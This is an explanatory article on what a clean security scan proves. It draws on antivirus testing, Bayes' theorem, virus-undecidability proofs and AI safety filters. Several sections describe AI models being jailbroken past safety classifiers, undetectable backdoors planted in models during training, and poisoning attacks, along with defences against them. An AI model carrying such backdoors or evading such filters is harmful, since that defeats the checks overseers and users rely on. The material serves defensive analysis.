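# How much a clean automated safety scan should reassure: evidence from antivirus evasion and AI safety filters

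## What a scan measures and what a clean result means

In an automated safety scan, a program examines an item, such as a file, a message or an AI model, and reports whether it found anything harmful. The most familiar kind is antivirus software, which looks for malware, meaning programs that steal, spy or do damage. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, published in 2013 by the US standards agency NIST, describes antivirus software as the most common technical control against malware. AI developers now run similar scans on users' prompts, their models' answers and the models themselves. A clean result, also called a null result, means that the scan found nothing harmful, and somebody usually acts on it by opening the attachment or letting the answer through. A clean result is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence varies enormously,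 and it is weakest when the item's maker could test it against the scanner beforehand.

### How scanners work

The simplest method is to compare files against signatures, which are records of features that identify malware somebody has already caught. A vendor's analysts write the signatures and send them to the scanner on each customer's machine. This works very well on known malware and poorly on anything new, and the vendor has to update the list constantly.

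Microsoft's documentation for its Defender antivirus program describes several broader methods. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, flag files whose features resemble those of known malware, to catch new threats and altered versions of old ones. Classifiers are statistical models trained on many examples to tell harmful files from harmless ones. Defender runs small classifiers on the user's machine, which return a verdict within milliseconds, and larger ones on Microsoft's servers, which analyze the full contents of a suspicious file while Defender blocks it.

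All of these can work as static analysis, which means judging a file from its contents without running it. The contents may reveal little, because many developers, both honest and criminal, use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents appear only when it runs. Defender therefore has an emulator, which imitates a computer so that a packed file unpacks itself under observation. It also has a sandbox, an isolated test machine where suspicious files run while a classifier analyses what they do. Another component watches programs running on the user's own computer. It can still stop an attack, but only after someone has trusted the file enough to open it.

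*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the opposite strategy in the neighbouring field of intrusion detection, where software searches a computer's activity records for signs of a break-in. The software flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. This can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

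An engine is one vendor's scanning program. VirusTotal is an online service that lets users check a file with many engines at once. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses over 70 scanners and blocklists and shares results with the vendors, who use them to improve their products.

AI developers have built counterparts to much of this. A safety filter is a separate classifier that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs. One of its main uses is to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic trained on artificial examples, which it generated from written rules about what its model Claude may and may not help with. Other scans examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)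 distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. One is to hide malicious code in the model's files, and ordinary malware scanning is the first defence against that. The other is to plant a backdoor during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, stored in the model's numerical weights, that appears only when a secret trigger is present. It contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find, so Microsoft's scanner searches the model for statistical traces that such training tends to leave and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

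### From error rates to the risk that remains

All these scanners can err in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the scanner passes as clean. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful items in a stated test set that the scanner flags, and the miss rate is the share it passes, so a detection rate of 99% means a miss rate of 1%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before scanning, so it does not depend on the scanner.

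Axelsson points out that these error rates run in the wrong direction for the user. A tester starts with items known to be harmful and counts the alarms. A user starts with the absence of an alarm and wants to know about harm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, connects the two. Write H for "the item is harmful" and C for "the scan came back clean". Then:

P(H given C) = P(H) × P(C given H) ÷ P(C)

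P(not H given C) = P(not H) × P(C given not H) ÷ P(C)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(C), which nobody needs to know, and leaves a statement about odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless:

odds of harm after a clean result = odds of harm before × (miss rate ÷ share of harmless items that pass)

Doctors use the same formula for negative test results. They call the fraction in brackets the negative likelihood ratio, which *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* defines as the false negative rate divided by the true negative rate. *Moving beyond sensitivity and specificity*, an article for clinicians, gives the example of a woman whose doctor puts her chance of a deep vein thrombosis at 17%. A blood test detects 89% of such clots and is negative for 77% of people without one. The ratio is 0.11 ÷ 0.77, or 0.14, and a negative test lowers her chance to about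 3%.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are harmful. Its scanner catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All files | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

Before the scan, a file picked at random had a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful. One of the 9,802 files that pass is harmful, so a clean result lowers the risk to about 1 in 9,800. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 0.01 ÷ 0.99 gives odds of 1 to 9,801.

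That is an impressive gain, and all of it comes from the 99% detection rate. If the false alarm rate goes up tenfold, to 10%, the risk in a clean file is still only 1 in 8,911. Lowering the detection rate has a very different effect:

| Detection rate | Harmful files that pass | All files that pass | Risk in a clean file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 9,802 | 1 in 9,802 |
| 90% | 10 | 9,811 | about 1 in 981 |
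| 50% | 50 | 9,851 | about 1 in 197 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row the scanner flags harmful and harmless files equally often, and a clean result changes nothing.

When threats are rare, even a bad scanner's clean results are almost always correct. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces a million activity records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. He notes that a record that raises no alarm is then almost certain to be safe, whatever the detection rate. A detector that never raised an alarm would still be right about 99.998% of the records it passed. If a vendor reports that nearly every file its product passed was harmless, that may show only that most files are harmless.

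Axelsson's own concern was false alarms. Even if his detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". False alarms also affect what a clean result means, because most scanners have a threshold, and a setting that produces fewer false alarms generally lets more harmful items pass. Anthropic describes such a setting, a "safety margin", for the filters on its model Claude Fable 5. The margin blocks many requests that are probably benign, and the company can adjust its size to be more confident of catching harmful ones.

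A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, observe that a vendor could inflate its score in a demonstration by choosing a more aggressive setting than any customer would tolerate. Some testers guard against this by limiting false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* sets a ceiling of 0.05%, which the testers measure on a random selection of harmless programs. Anthropic reports that its newer filters refused the same share of harmless queries during a month of real use. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that no test of false alarms can be definitive, because no complete collection of legitimate files exists. Nobody has a complete collection of harmful files either, and detection is harder to measure than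 false alarms because the makers of harmful files have good reason to keep the newest ones from testers.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

A detection rate is measured on a particular set of harmful items, and it carries over to a new item only if that item resembles those in the set. Berlin and Saxe doubt that the usual test samples resemble new malware very closely. They write that most of these samples already circulate in large sharing networks such as VirusTotal, and that big vendors may have seen them months earlier, so a product can score well on files its makers have already studied.

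The same question applies to recent figures for AI filters. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the company admitted the classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding. The 99% is a real achievement against a known threat, and Anthropic claimed it only for that technique. It doesn't measure the miss rate for other techniques, so the worked example's 1 in 9,800 can't be applied to requests that use them.

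Sometimes the test set is whatever another detector flags. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a screen in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the screen flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. By the formula, a clean result divides the odds that the stronger classifier would flag the conversation by about 4.5, and the odds that it would flag it as high-priority by about 16. These figures leave out harmful conversations that both detectors miss. Detectors do have such gaps, since Zhang and colleagues also report that their screen revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

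Medical writers often treat a test's likelihood ratio as fixed. *Moving beyond sensitivity and specificity* lists as an advantage of these ratios that they "do not vary in different populations or settings". This is a reasonable approximation for a blood test if the patients resemble those in the original trials. Blood clots don't change in response to a new test, but malware authors change their files, and some check the changed files against the scanner before release.

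A small change to the worked example shows how much this can raise the risk. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful files come from people who tested each file on this scanner and released it only once it passed. All ten get through, and the clean result carries no information about them because their makers had made sure of it in advance. The scanner catches 99% of the other 90, so about one more gets through, and 11 of the 9,812 clean files are harmful. The risk is now about 1 in 890, eleven times the risk calculated from the advertised rate, although the scanner still scores 99% on the old test set.

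### Three claims a clean result may support

People take a clean result as support for claims of different strength. The weakest is that the item matches none of the patterns the scanner checks for. A stronger claim is that the item is probably harmless, and the strongest is that no capable adversary got past the scanner.

A clean scan directly establishes little more than that an item matches nothing known. VirusTotal's *What does the green circle with a white tick mark icon mean?* explains that the service avoids calling an undetected file "clean" or "innocuous" because engines "just flag maliciousness" and do not certify that a file is good. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, the documentation for a service that also runs files through partner engines, lists separate result codes for "undetected", which means that the engine returned no verdict, and "harmless", which means that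 it classified the file as not malicious. Other codes record that an engine ran out of time, failed or could not read that type of file, so a report with no detections can include engines that never completed a scan. Each result also gives the date of the engine's last signature update, and "known" means known to the vendor by that date.

Concluding that a file that passed is "probably harmless" requires a base rate as well as a miss rate. In the worked example, every file that passed is very probably harmless. If half of the incoming files had been harmful, as might be true of attachments in a suspicious mailbox, the same scanner with the same error rates would leave a 1 in 100 risk in each file that passed, the same as for an unscanned file in the original example. The conclusion also applies only to individual files, and many threats can still get through in total. Microsoft states that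 Defender blocks five billion threats a month. If that were 99% of the threats that reached it, about 50 million a month would still get past, even though almost any single file that passed would be safe to open.

Even when every file that scans clean is probably harmless, the claim that no capable adversary got through can be false, as in the worked example, where one of the 9,802 clean files is harmful. That file may be common malware that the scanner missed by chance, but if somebody built it to pass, it is more likely to be the one that matters most. In a 2013 guide, NIST found antivirus software highly effective on known malware and less so on the "highly customized, tailored malware" that attackers increasingly used. Products that rely more on classifiers and sandboxes may do better on tailored files than the guide suggests. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that testing AI models for known behaviours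 is relatively straightforward, while assurance against unknown or evolving manipulation is harder. A company that wants to claim that no capable adversary got through needs to know how often its scanner misses items built to beat it, which a high score on last year's malware doesn't measure.

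## Proofs about what no scanner can guarantee

Unlike a test, which covers only the items in its test set, a mathematical proof can cover every item that anyone could build, so it might show how a scanner would fare against a capable adversary. Most known proofs show what scanners can't guarantee. The proofs about viruses establish that no scanner can be free of errors, but not how often a real scanner errs. A 2022 theorem about AI models covers fewer cases, but in those cases a clean scan provides almost no reassurance.

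### Cohen's contradiction

The computer scientist Fred Cohen began the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes altered, into them. A virus does not have to cause damage. A program that compressed other programs to save space, and asked permission first, would still be a virus if it copied itself into them.

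*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that perfect virus detection is impossible. Suppose a detector could take any program, always finish, and correctly report whether the program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector reports. If the detector reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector reports no virus, the program infects other files, so it is one. Either report is wrong, so no such detector can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

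The proof assumes a detector that judges every possible program without error, programs that can run the detector themselves, and a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that real computers have finite memory, so in theory one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has more possible states than the known universe has atoms.

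Cohen's detector classifies a program by its contents, as static analysis does. He extended the result to behaviour with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it acts as one only on particular inputs. To predict when it will do so, a detector would have to classify those inputs by their contents, which is the original problem. Evans is more hopeful about software that watches a program run and blocks harmful actions. He sees no theoretical reason why it could not be perfect, if somebody could define harmful behaviour precisely enough without also blocking useful programs. This is compatible with Cohen's result, which is about predicting behaviour rather than interrupting it. But software that interrupts a running program doesn't provide a clean result beforehand,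 which is what people want from a scan.

Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, object that Cohen's proof isn't really about viruses. The proof would work equally well if the instruction to infect a file were replaced with a harmless one, so Cohen had rediscovered a standard result about whether two programs are equivalent. This is a fair criticism, but it makes the limit broader. Evans reaches the same limit directly from Turing's proof that no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops. If we take any program, prevent it from infecting anything itself, and add an instruction to infect a file once it finishes, the combined program is a virus only if the original eventually stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Similar reasoning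 applies to stealing passwords or almost any other behaviour, so a different definition of malware would not avoid the difficulty.

### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen proved that for any detector, some virus can get past it, though the virus may be different for each detector. He thought that for any particular virus, some detector could catch it. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved this false for detectors that may raise no false alarms, by describing a single virus on which every detector makes a mistake.

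Because some viruses change form as they spread, the proof treats a virus as a whole family of programs that produce one another. The family is so varied that, for any proposed detector, there is a candidate member that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector passes it. If the detector flags this program, the program never spreads, so it doesn't belong to the family and the flag is a false alarm. If the detector passes it, the program spreads and does belong, so the detector has missed a virus. The result holds even if an analyst has a sample of the virus and has studied it completely, and even if mistaking one virus for another doesn't count as an error.

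Chess and White thought their proof had little immediate practical impact. The false alarm in it concerns a program that fails to spread only because the detector flagged it, and no customer would complain about losing such a program. They saw no reason why a detector could not catch this virus well enough for all practical purposes. Such a detector would flag many harmless programs, but those programs have never been on anyone's computer and never will be, so they would not raise the false alarm rate that a vendor's customers experience.

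### What the virus proofs leave open

Neither proof gives a miss rate. Each shows that a detector makes at least one mistake among infinitely many possible programs, whether it misses one virus in a billion or half of them. The proofs also don't determine whether that mistake will be a miss or a false alarm. Evans notes that a detector could avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. Vendors choose something in between, and only measurement can show how well their scanners perform.

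Cohen had already suggested this compromise in 1984. He proposed flagging behaviour that is rare in normal use once it passes some threshold, and accepting that this would catch some harmless programs and miss some viruses. He also saw that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, which is the weakness that matters most for a clean result. He suggested using a threshold that adapts, so that attackers can't easily work out where it is.

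A stricter policy is to run only approved programs. The proofs don't apply here because the software only checks whether a program is on a list, and refuses any that isn't, even if it is harmless. Thimbleby and colleagues observe that virus detection becomes trivial when the set of programs is fixed, as on a calculator or a dedicated word processor. But they warn that locking a disk doesn't reveal an existing infection, and that an unmodified program may still do harm if someone alters the data it reads. Cohen found that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. An approved list is less drastic, but somebody still has to decide what goes on it, and may well use a scanner to decide.

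### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The virus proofs depend on a peculiar program that nobody has much reason to write. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that could be profitable. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to alter an application slightly so that the model approves it.

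A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. "Efficient" means roughly that the test's running time stays manageable as the model grows. Like most proofs in cryptography, these are conditional, because they show only that anyone who could find the backdoor efficiently could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The theorem's scope depends on what the tester may examine.

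| What the tester may examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Models that use random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The query result relies on this difference between checking a signature and producing one. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original give different answers, so the bank could test the model on a million past applications without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide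 this backdoor from someone who inspects the model's weights. That person might notice the backdoor but still could not find an input that triggers it.

For two narrower kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The first uses random Fourier features, in which a single layer of randomly chosen cosine functions feeds a simple classifier. Its proof assumes the hardness of lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions and also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The second is a ReLU network, which uses a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data (sparse PCA). In both cases a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed method on the agreed data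 and needs to control only the random numbers, so a client who audits just the data and the code would miss the tampering.

Unlike the virus proofs, these theorems let us estimate how much evidence a clean result provides. If no efficient test can distinguish tampered models from untampered ones, any practical scanner must flag both about equally often. A scanner that flags 1% of untampered models will flag about 1% of these tampered ones, so a clean result will leave the odds of such a backdoor practically unchanged. The same scan might still be good evidence against cruder backdoors, but only experiments with actual searches can show whether it is.

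The models in the two weight-inspection results are much simpler than those in wide use. Developers usually start a neural network from random numbers and then train it further. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these hidden backdoors would survive that training, so they describe the result as a proof of concept. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based backdoor is weaker than it looks, because someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that are at least as effective.

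Bogdanov and colleagues show that backdoors can also be undetectable in networks with many layers. Their result requires that the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor gives the trainer pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell tampered models from honest ones, because the two are statistically so similar. If the statistical distance between them were one percentage point, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of honest models could catch at most 2% of tampered ones. Other researchers extended the theory to some language models in 2024. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, that work is far from practical, and even its honest models have to contain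 deliberately scrambled circuits.

An attacker who can only slip bad examples into somebody else's training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on such examples. He proves that if such a backdoor works well for the attacker, it is feasible to reconstruct its trigger rule, because the model itself has to learn the rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded or failed together. But Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and his defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which someone with only a clean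 scan usually lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if a scan can't find it, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do so. The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure with properly generated random numbers, but this takes considerably more work than the training alone and is much harder to arrange when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power. The client could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive any amount of further training. The client could also average the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, but this works only if the client knows how large the attacker's alterations can be.

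Two of the same researchers later developed a more ambitious method. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit as a clock does, and gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To add two numbers, the user picks a random number, has the program add it to the first and subtract it from the second, and then has the program add the two results, so that the random amounts cancel out. Each attempt uses the program three times and so fails at most 45% of the time. The majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

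Something similar works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. To replace the model's answer to a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at random points on lines through that input and uses the results to work out what the answer should be. An attacker can corrupt the answer to any chosen input, but corrupting the answers to most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate. For weighted sums, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, so the method can take much less computation than training a new model. However, the model has to be considerably more accurate on typical inputs than the defender's corrected answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that every such method needs assumptions about the data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach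 could work on real models, but what a language model computes is far more complex than a weighted sum.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defence that checks each input a model receives, rather than the model itself. Given the model and one input, the defender must decide whether that input is the backdoor's trigger. They prove that efficient defence is possible for every class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. For moderately sized decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, checking takes even less computation than learning if all inputs are equally likely. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the much broader class of all moderately sized circuits. The positive results also require the trigger to be random, because an attacker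 who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

Filters that check prompts face a related limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, if certain time-consuming cryptographic puzzles exist, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. However, the model used in the proof may be contrived.

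## Laboratory tests of antivirus products

The proofs don't give a miss rate, but independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria and AV-TEST in Germany measure it for antivirus products several times a year. In their 2026 tests, most products stopped more than 99% of common malware. But vendors had already had time to study much of that malware, and the products could watch each file run before the testers recorded a miss. A scan is much less reliable for a new file built for a particular target.

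### From a malicious file to a score

For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products in March. It collected 10,000 malicious files, partly by using telemetry (data that installed security software sends back to its makers) to identify recent malware that was endangering users. It grouped similar variants so that no single piece of malware would dominate the set. The laboratory stopped collecting files at the beginning of February. A month later, it installed each product, with default settings and the latest updates, on a fully updated Windows 11 system.

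Each product scanned all the files both with and without an internet connection, because many vendors keep part of their detection on their own servers. The testers then ran every file that had passed all the scans, to give components that watch running programs a chance to catch it. They recorded a miss if the product failed to prevent or reverse all the malware's changes to the computer within a set time. A product got half credit if it asked the user whether to let a suspicious file run and the wrong answer would let the malware in.

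The testers also scanned and ran a collection of clean files to count false alarms, which can make a product lose its award. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate in March, at 99.98%, but each flagged 19 clean files. They received a lower award than Kaspersky, which scored 99.97% with two false alarms.

### Scanning a file and surviving it

The March test produced separate figures for scanning and for overall protection.

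| 20 consumer products, March 2026 | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, offline scan | 56.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Detection rate, online scan | 88.2% | 96.8% | about 99% |
| Protection rate, after running the file | 99.09% | 99.79% | 99.98% |
| False alarms (number of clean files) | 2 | 14 | 54 |

A clean result comes from the scan alone, so it should be judged by the detection rate rather than the protection rate that vendors like to advertise. On average, the products missed 3.2% of the harmful files in the online scan and 0.21% by the end of the test. If 1% of incoming files are harmful, as in the earlier example, a file that scans clean has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful. The risk falls to about 1 in 47,000 only for someone who opens the file on a computer where the product is still running. AV-Comparatives considers the scan's detection rate essential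 for people who want to check a file before forwarding it, since the recipient may have no such protection.

A clean result can mean much less when the computer is offline. Panda's product detected 56.1% of the files offline and 88.2% online, whereas F-Secure's detected 98.6% and 99.1%. Panda also had the most false alarms, so a product with a poor detection rate doesn't necessarily raise fewer of them. Scanning with a second product doesn't always provide an independent check, because ten of the 20 products use the Avast, Avira or Bitdefender engine.

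AV-Comparatives runs a separate test for malware that arrives through the web, using live malicious addresses. Its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) says that staff evaluate tens of thousands of addresses a year and keep 100 cases a month. They discard many addresses, including duplicates, sites that disappear during the test and attacks that fail on a fully updated computer. In both this test and the malware test, they also drop some cases that every product caught, starting with the oldest, which makes the scores slightly worse.

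AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) gave its highest award to seven of 20 products. A forum discussion, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, quotes scores of 99% for Microsoft, with no false alarms, and 98.5% for ESET, with two false alarms. One participant pointed out that the difference in scores came to two cases out of 400.

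### Business products

Companies usually configure their own security software, so AV-Comparatives lets vendors choose the settings in its business tests. *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) reports on 16 products. They scored 95.5% to 100% on 200 web cases, with 0 to 16 false alarms. They scored 96.0% to 100% on 1,000 recent malware samples, and none flagged any common business software.

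AV-Comparatives (2026) later published results for the full period from March to June, covering 400 web cases and the same 1,000 samples. Bitdefender, Elastic and Kaspersky shared the best web score, 99.8%. The laboratory certified 15 of the 16 products. To qualify, a product needs only 90% in each test and must stay within limits on false alarms and slowdown, so certification alone doesn't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

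The choice of settings makes these scores harder to apply to an ordinary office. CrowdStrike turned its product up to "Extra Aggressive", and Elastic also chose an aggressive malware threshold. Elastic caught all 1,000 samples, but its rate of false alarms on non-business software was "high", which in this test means 31 to 65 wrongly flagged files. K7 kept its default settings and had the lowest malware score, though that may reflect its engine as much as its settings. A product tested with changed settings may not match its published score if a customer leaves it on the defaults, and some business products arrive with every protection feature switched off. AV-Comparatives requires each vendor to keep the same settings for every test in the series, so a vendor can't use one configuration to catch malware and another to score well on speed.

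AV-TEST uses larger sets. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) describes AV-TEST's March and April tests of 16 products on nearly 25,000 malware samples. Part of each test used brand-new malware. The other, much larger part used malware that had circulated in recent days, which vendors should already have known about. Seven products caught every sample. To check for false alarms, the testers copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files to the computers, installed and launched dozens of applications, and visited 500 websites. Several products flagged a single file.

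AV-TEST awards up to six points for protection, and a product can receive all six without detecting every malware sample. Products from Microworld, Sophos and Symantec each received six points with detection rates between 99.2% and 99.8% for new malware. Acronis and AhnLab received full marks in every category in the August 2026 results from AV-TEST (2026).

### No misses in 200 cases

Bitdefender and Elastic stopped all 200 web cases in March and April. This result limits how high their miss rates could plausibly be, but it does not show that they were zero.

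Suppose a product misses a share p of all the threats it will face, and the testers draw n of those threats at random. The chance that it stops any one of them is 1 − p, so the chance that it stops them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

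For a perfect score on 200 cases, the upper limit on the true miss rate is 1.5%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20. The web test for February and March 2025 had 212 cases, which would give a limit of 1.4%. The limit is 0.3% for Elastic's perfect score on 1,000 samples, and it would be 0.012% for a perfect score on 25,000.

The later business results show why the upper limit on the miss rate is a better guide than the score. Over the four months, Bitdefender and Elastic fell from 100% to 99.8%, equivalent to one miss in 400 cases. The products did not necessarily get worse, because a product with a constant miss rate of 0.25% would catch all of 200 cases about 60% of the time. With one miss in 400, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1.2%.

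Small differences in rank mean very little with so few cases. In March and April, Cisco missed three cases and Bitdefender missed none. If two products are equally good and three cases each get past only one of them, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three get past the same one. AV-Comparatives avoids reading too much into such gaps by sorting the scores in its consumer malware test into clusters before it gives awards.

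The rule of three accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the threats a user will face, and no laboratory can draw such a sample.

### Choosing the malware

Telemetry tends to cover malware that somebody has already noticed. A malicious file that has evaded every product and gone unreported is unlikely to reach a laboratory's test set, and its absence makes every product look better. Grouping similar variants keeps a common family from dominating the results, but it also means the score doesn't measure the share of attacks that a product would stop for a typical user. A family that accounts for a tenth of all infection attempts may make up far less than a tenth of the test.

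The 10,000 samples in AV-Comparatives' consumer test were all at least about a month old when the products scanned them. This is a sensible way to test protection against malware that is still spreading, but it provides little evidence of how well the products detect a malicious file on its first day.

A vendor's result can depend on the choice of samples. Sophos's business product missed 3.4% of AV-Comparatives' 1,000 samples in March 2026, but it never missed more than 0.8% in AV-TEST's tests that March and April. Both figures could be correct, since the laboratories may have used different settings as well as different malware, but a buyer who saw only one would have too much confidence in it.

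A much larger disagreement arose in 2012, when the security company Imperva claimed that antivirus products detected almost no new malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AV 'provides insufficient protection' claims new report*, Imperva collected 80 new viruses from dubious websites, infected servers and Russian forums. It submitted them to VirusTotal, which then used more than 40 engines, and repeated the scans weekly for six weeks. Imperva reported that the average detection rate for a newly created virus was 0%, and that it typically took four weeks for even a quarter of vendors to detect one. VirusTotal shares what it receives, so Imperva's first submission probably alerted the vendors, and malware that nobody submits could go undetected for longer.

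The industry objected strongly, especially after the *New York Times* and *The Register* repeated the claim uncritically. David Emm of Kaspersky said that VirusTotal's engines weren't necessarily the latest versions and that its results showed only signature detection, not the behavioural detection that might protect a customer. He added that malware writers can use VirusTotal too, and vendors didn't want to help them test their malware. David Harley of ESET said that VirusTotal was never meant to compare products and that there was "more than a whiff of marketing" about the exercise.

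Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) made a similar argument about such claims in general. VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the engines, whereas most people use the desktop versions. Spam filters and web security products also consider where a file came from, which is usually why they block it. The engine often scans only a wrapping of packers and junk code, which malware authors can easily change, and a full product may still stop the harmful program inside once it emerges. The article concedes that command-line engines matter, because spam filters and web security products use them too.

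These are good reasons not to treat Imperva's 0% as a measure of how often a complete antivirus product fails. The 80 files also came from criminal forums, so they aren't a random sample of what users encounter. But the low scores are relevant to someone who uploads a suspicious attachment to VirusTotal and sees no detections, because that person gets the engines without most of the additional protection, on a file that may be only hours old. Researchers have tried to avoid hand-picked samples by recording what reached the computers of 50 volunteers, and by following files on VirusTotal over long periods.

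### Tests that imitate targeted attacks

Both laboratories also test products against attacks their own staff build to resemble those of skilled intruders. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) ran 15 such attacks against eight consumer products that autumn. An attack counted as successful if it gave the testers stable remote control of the computer. The products blocked between 12 and 15 attacks each, and none did so by indiscriminately blocking legitimate activity. In the business version, AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)* (2025), six products blocked between 9 and 15 attacks each.

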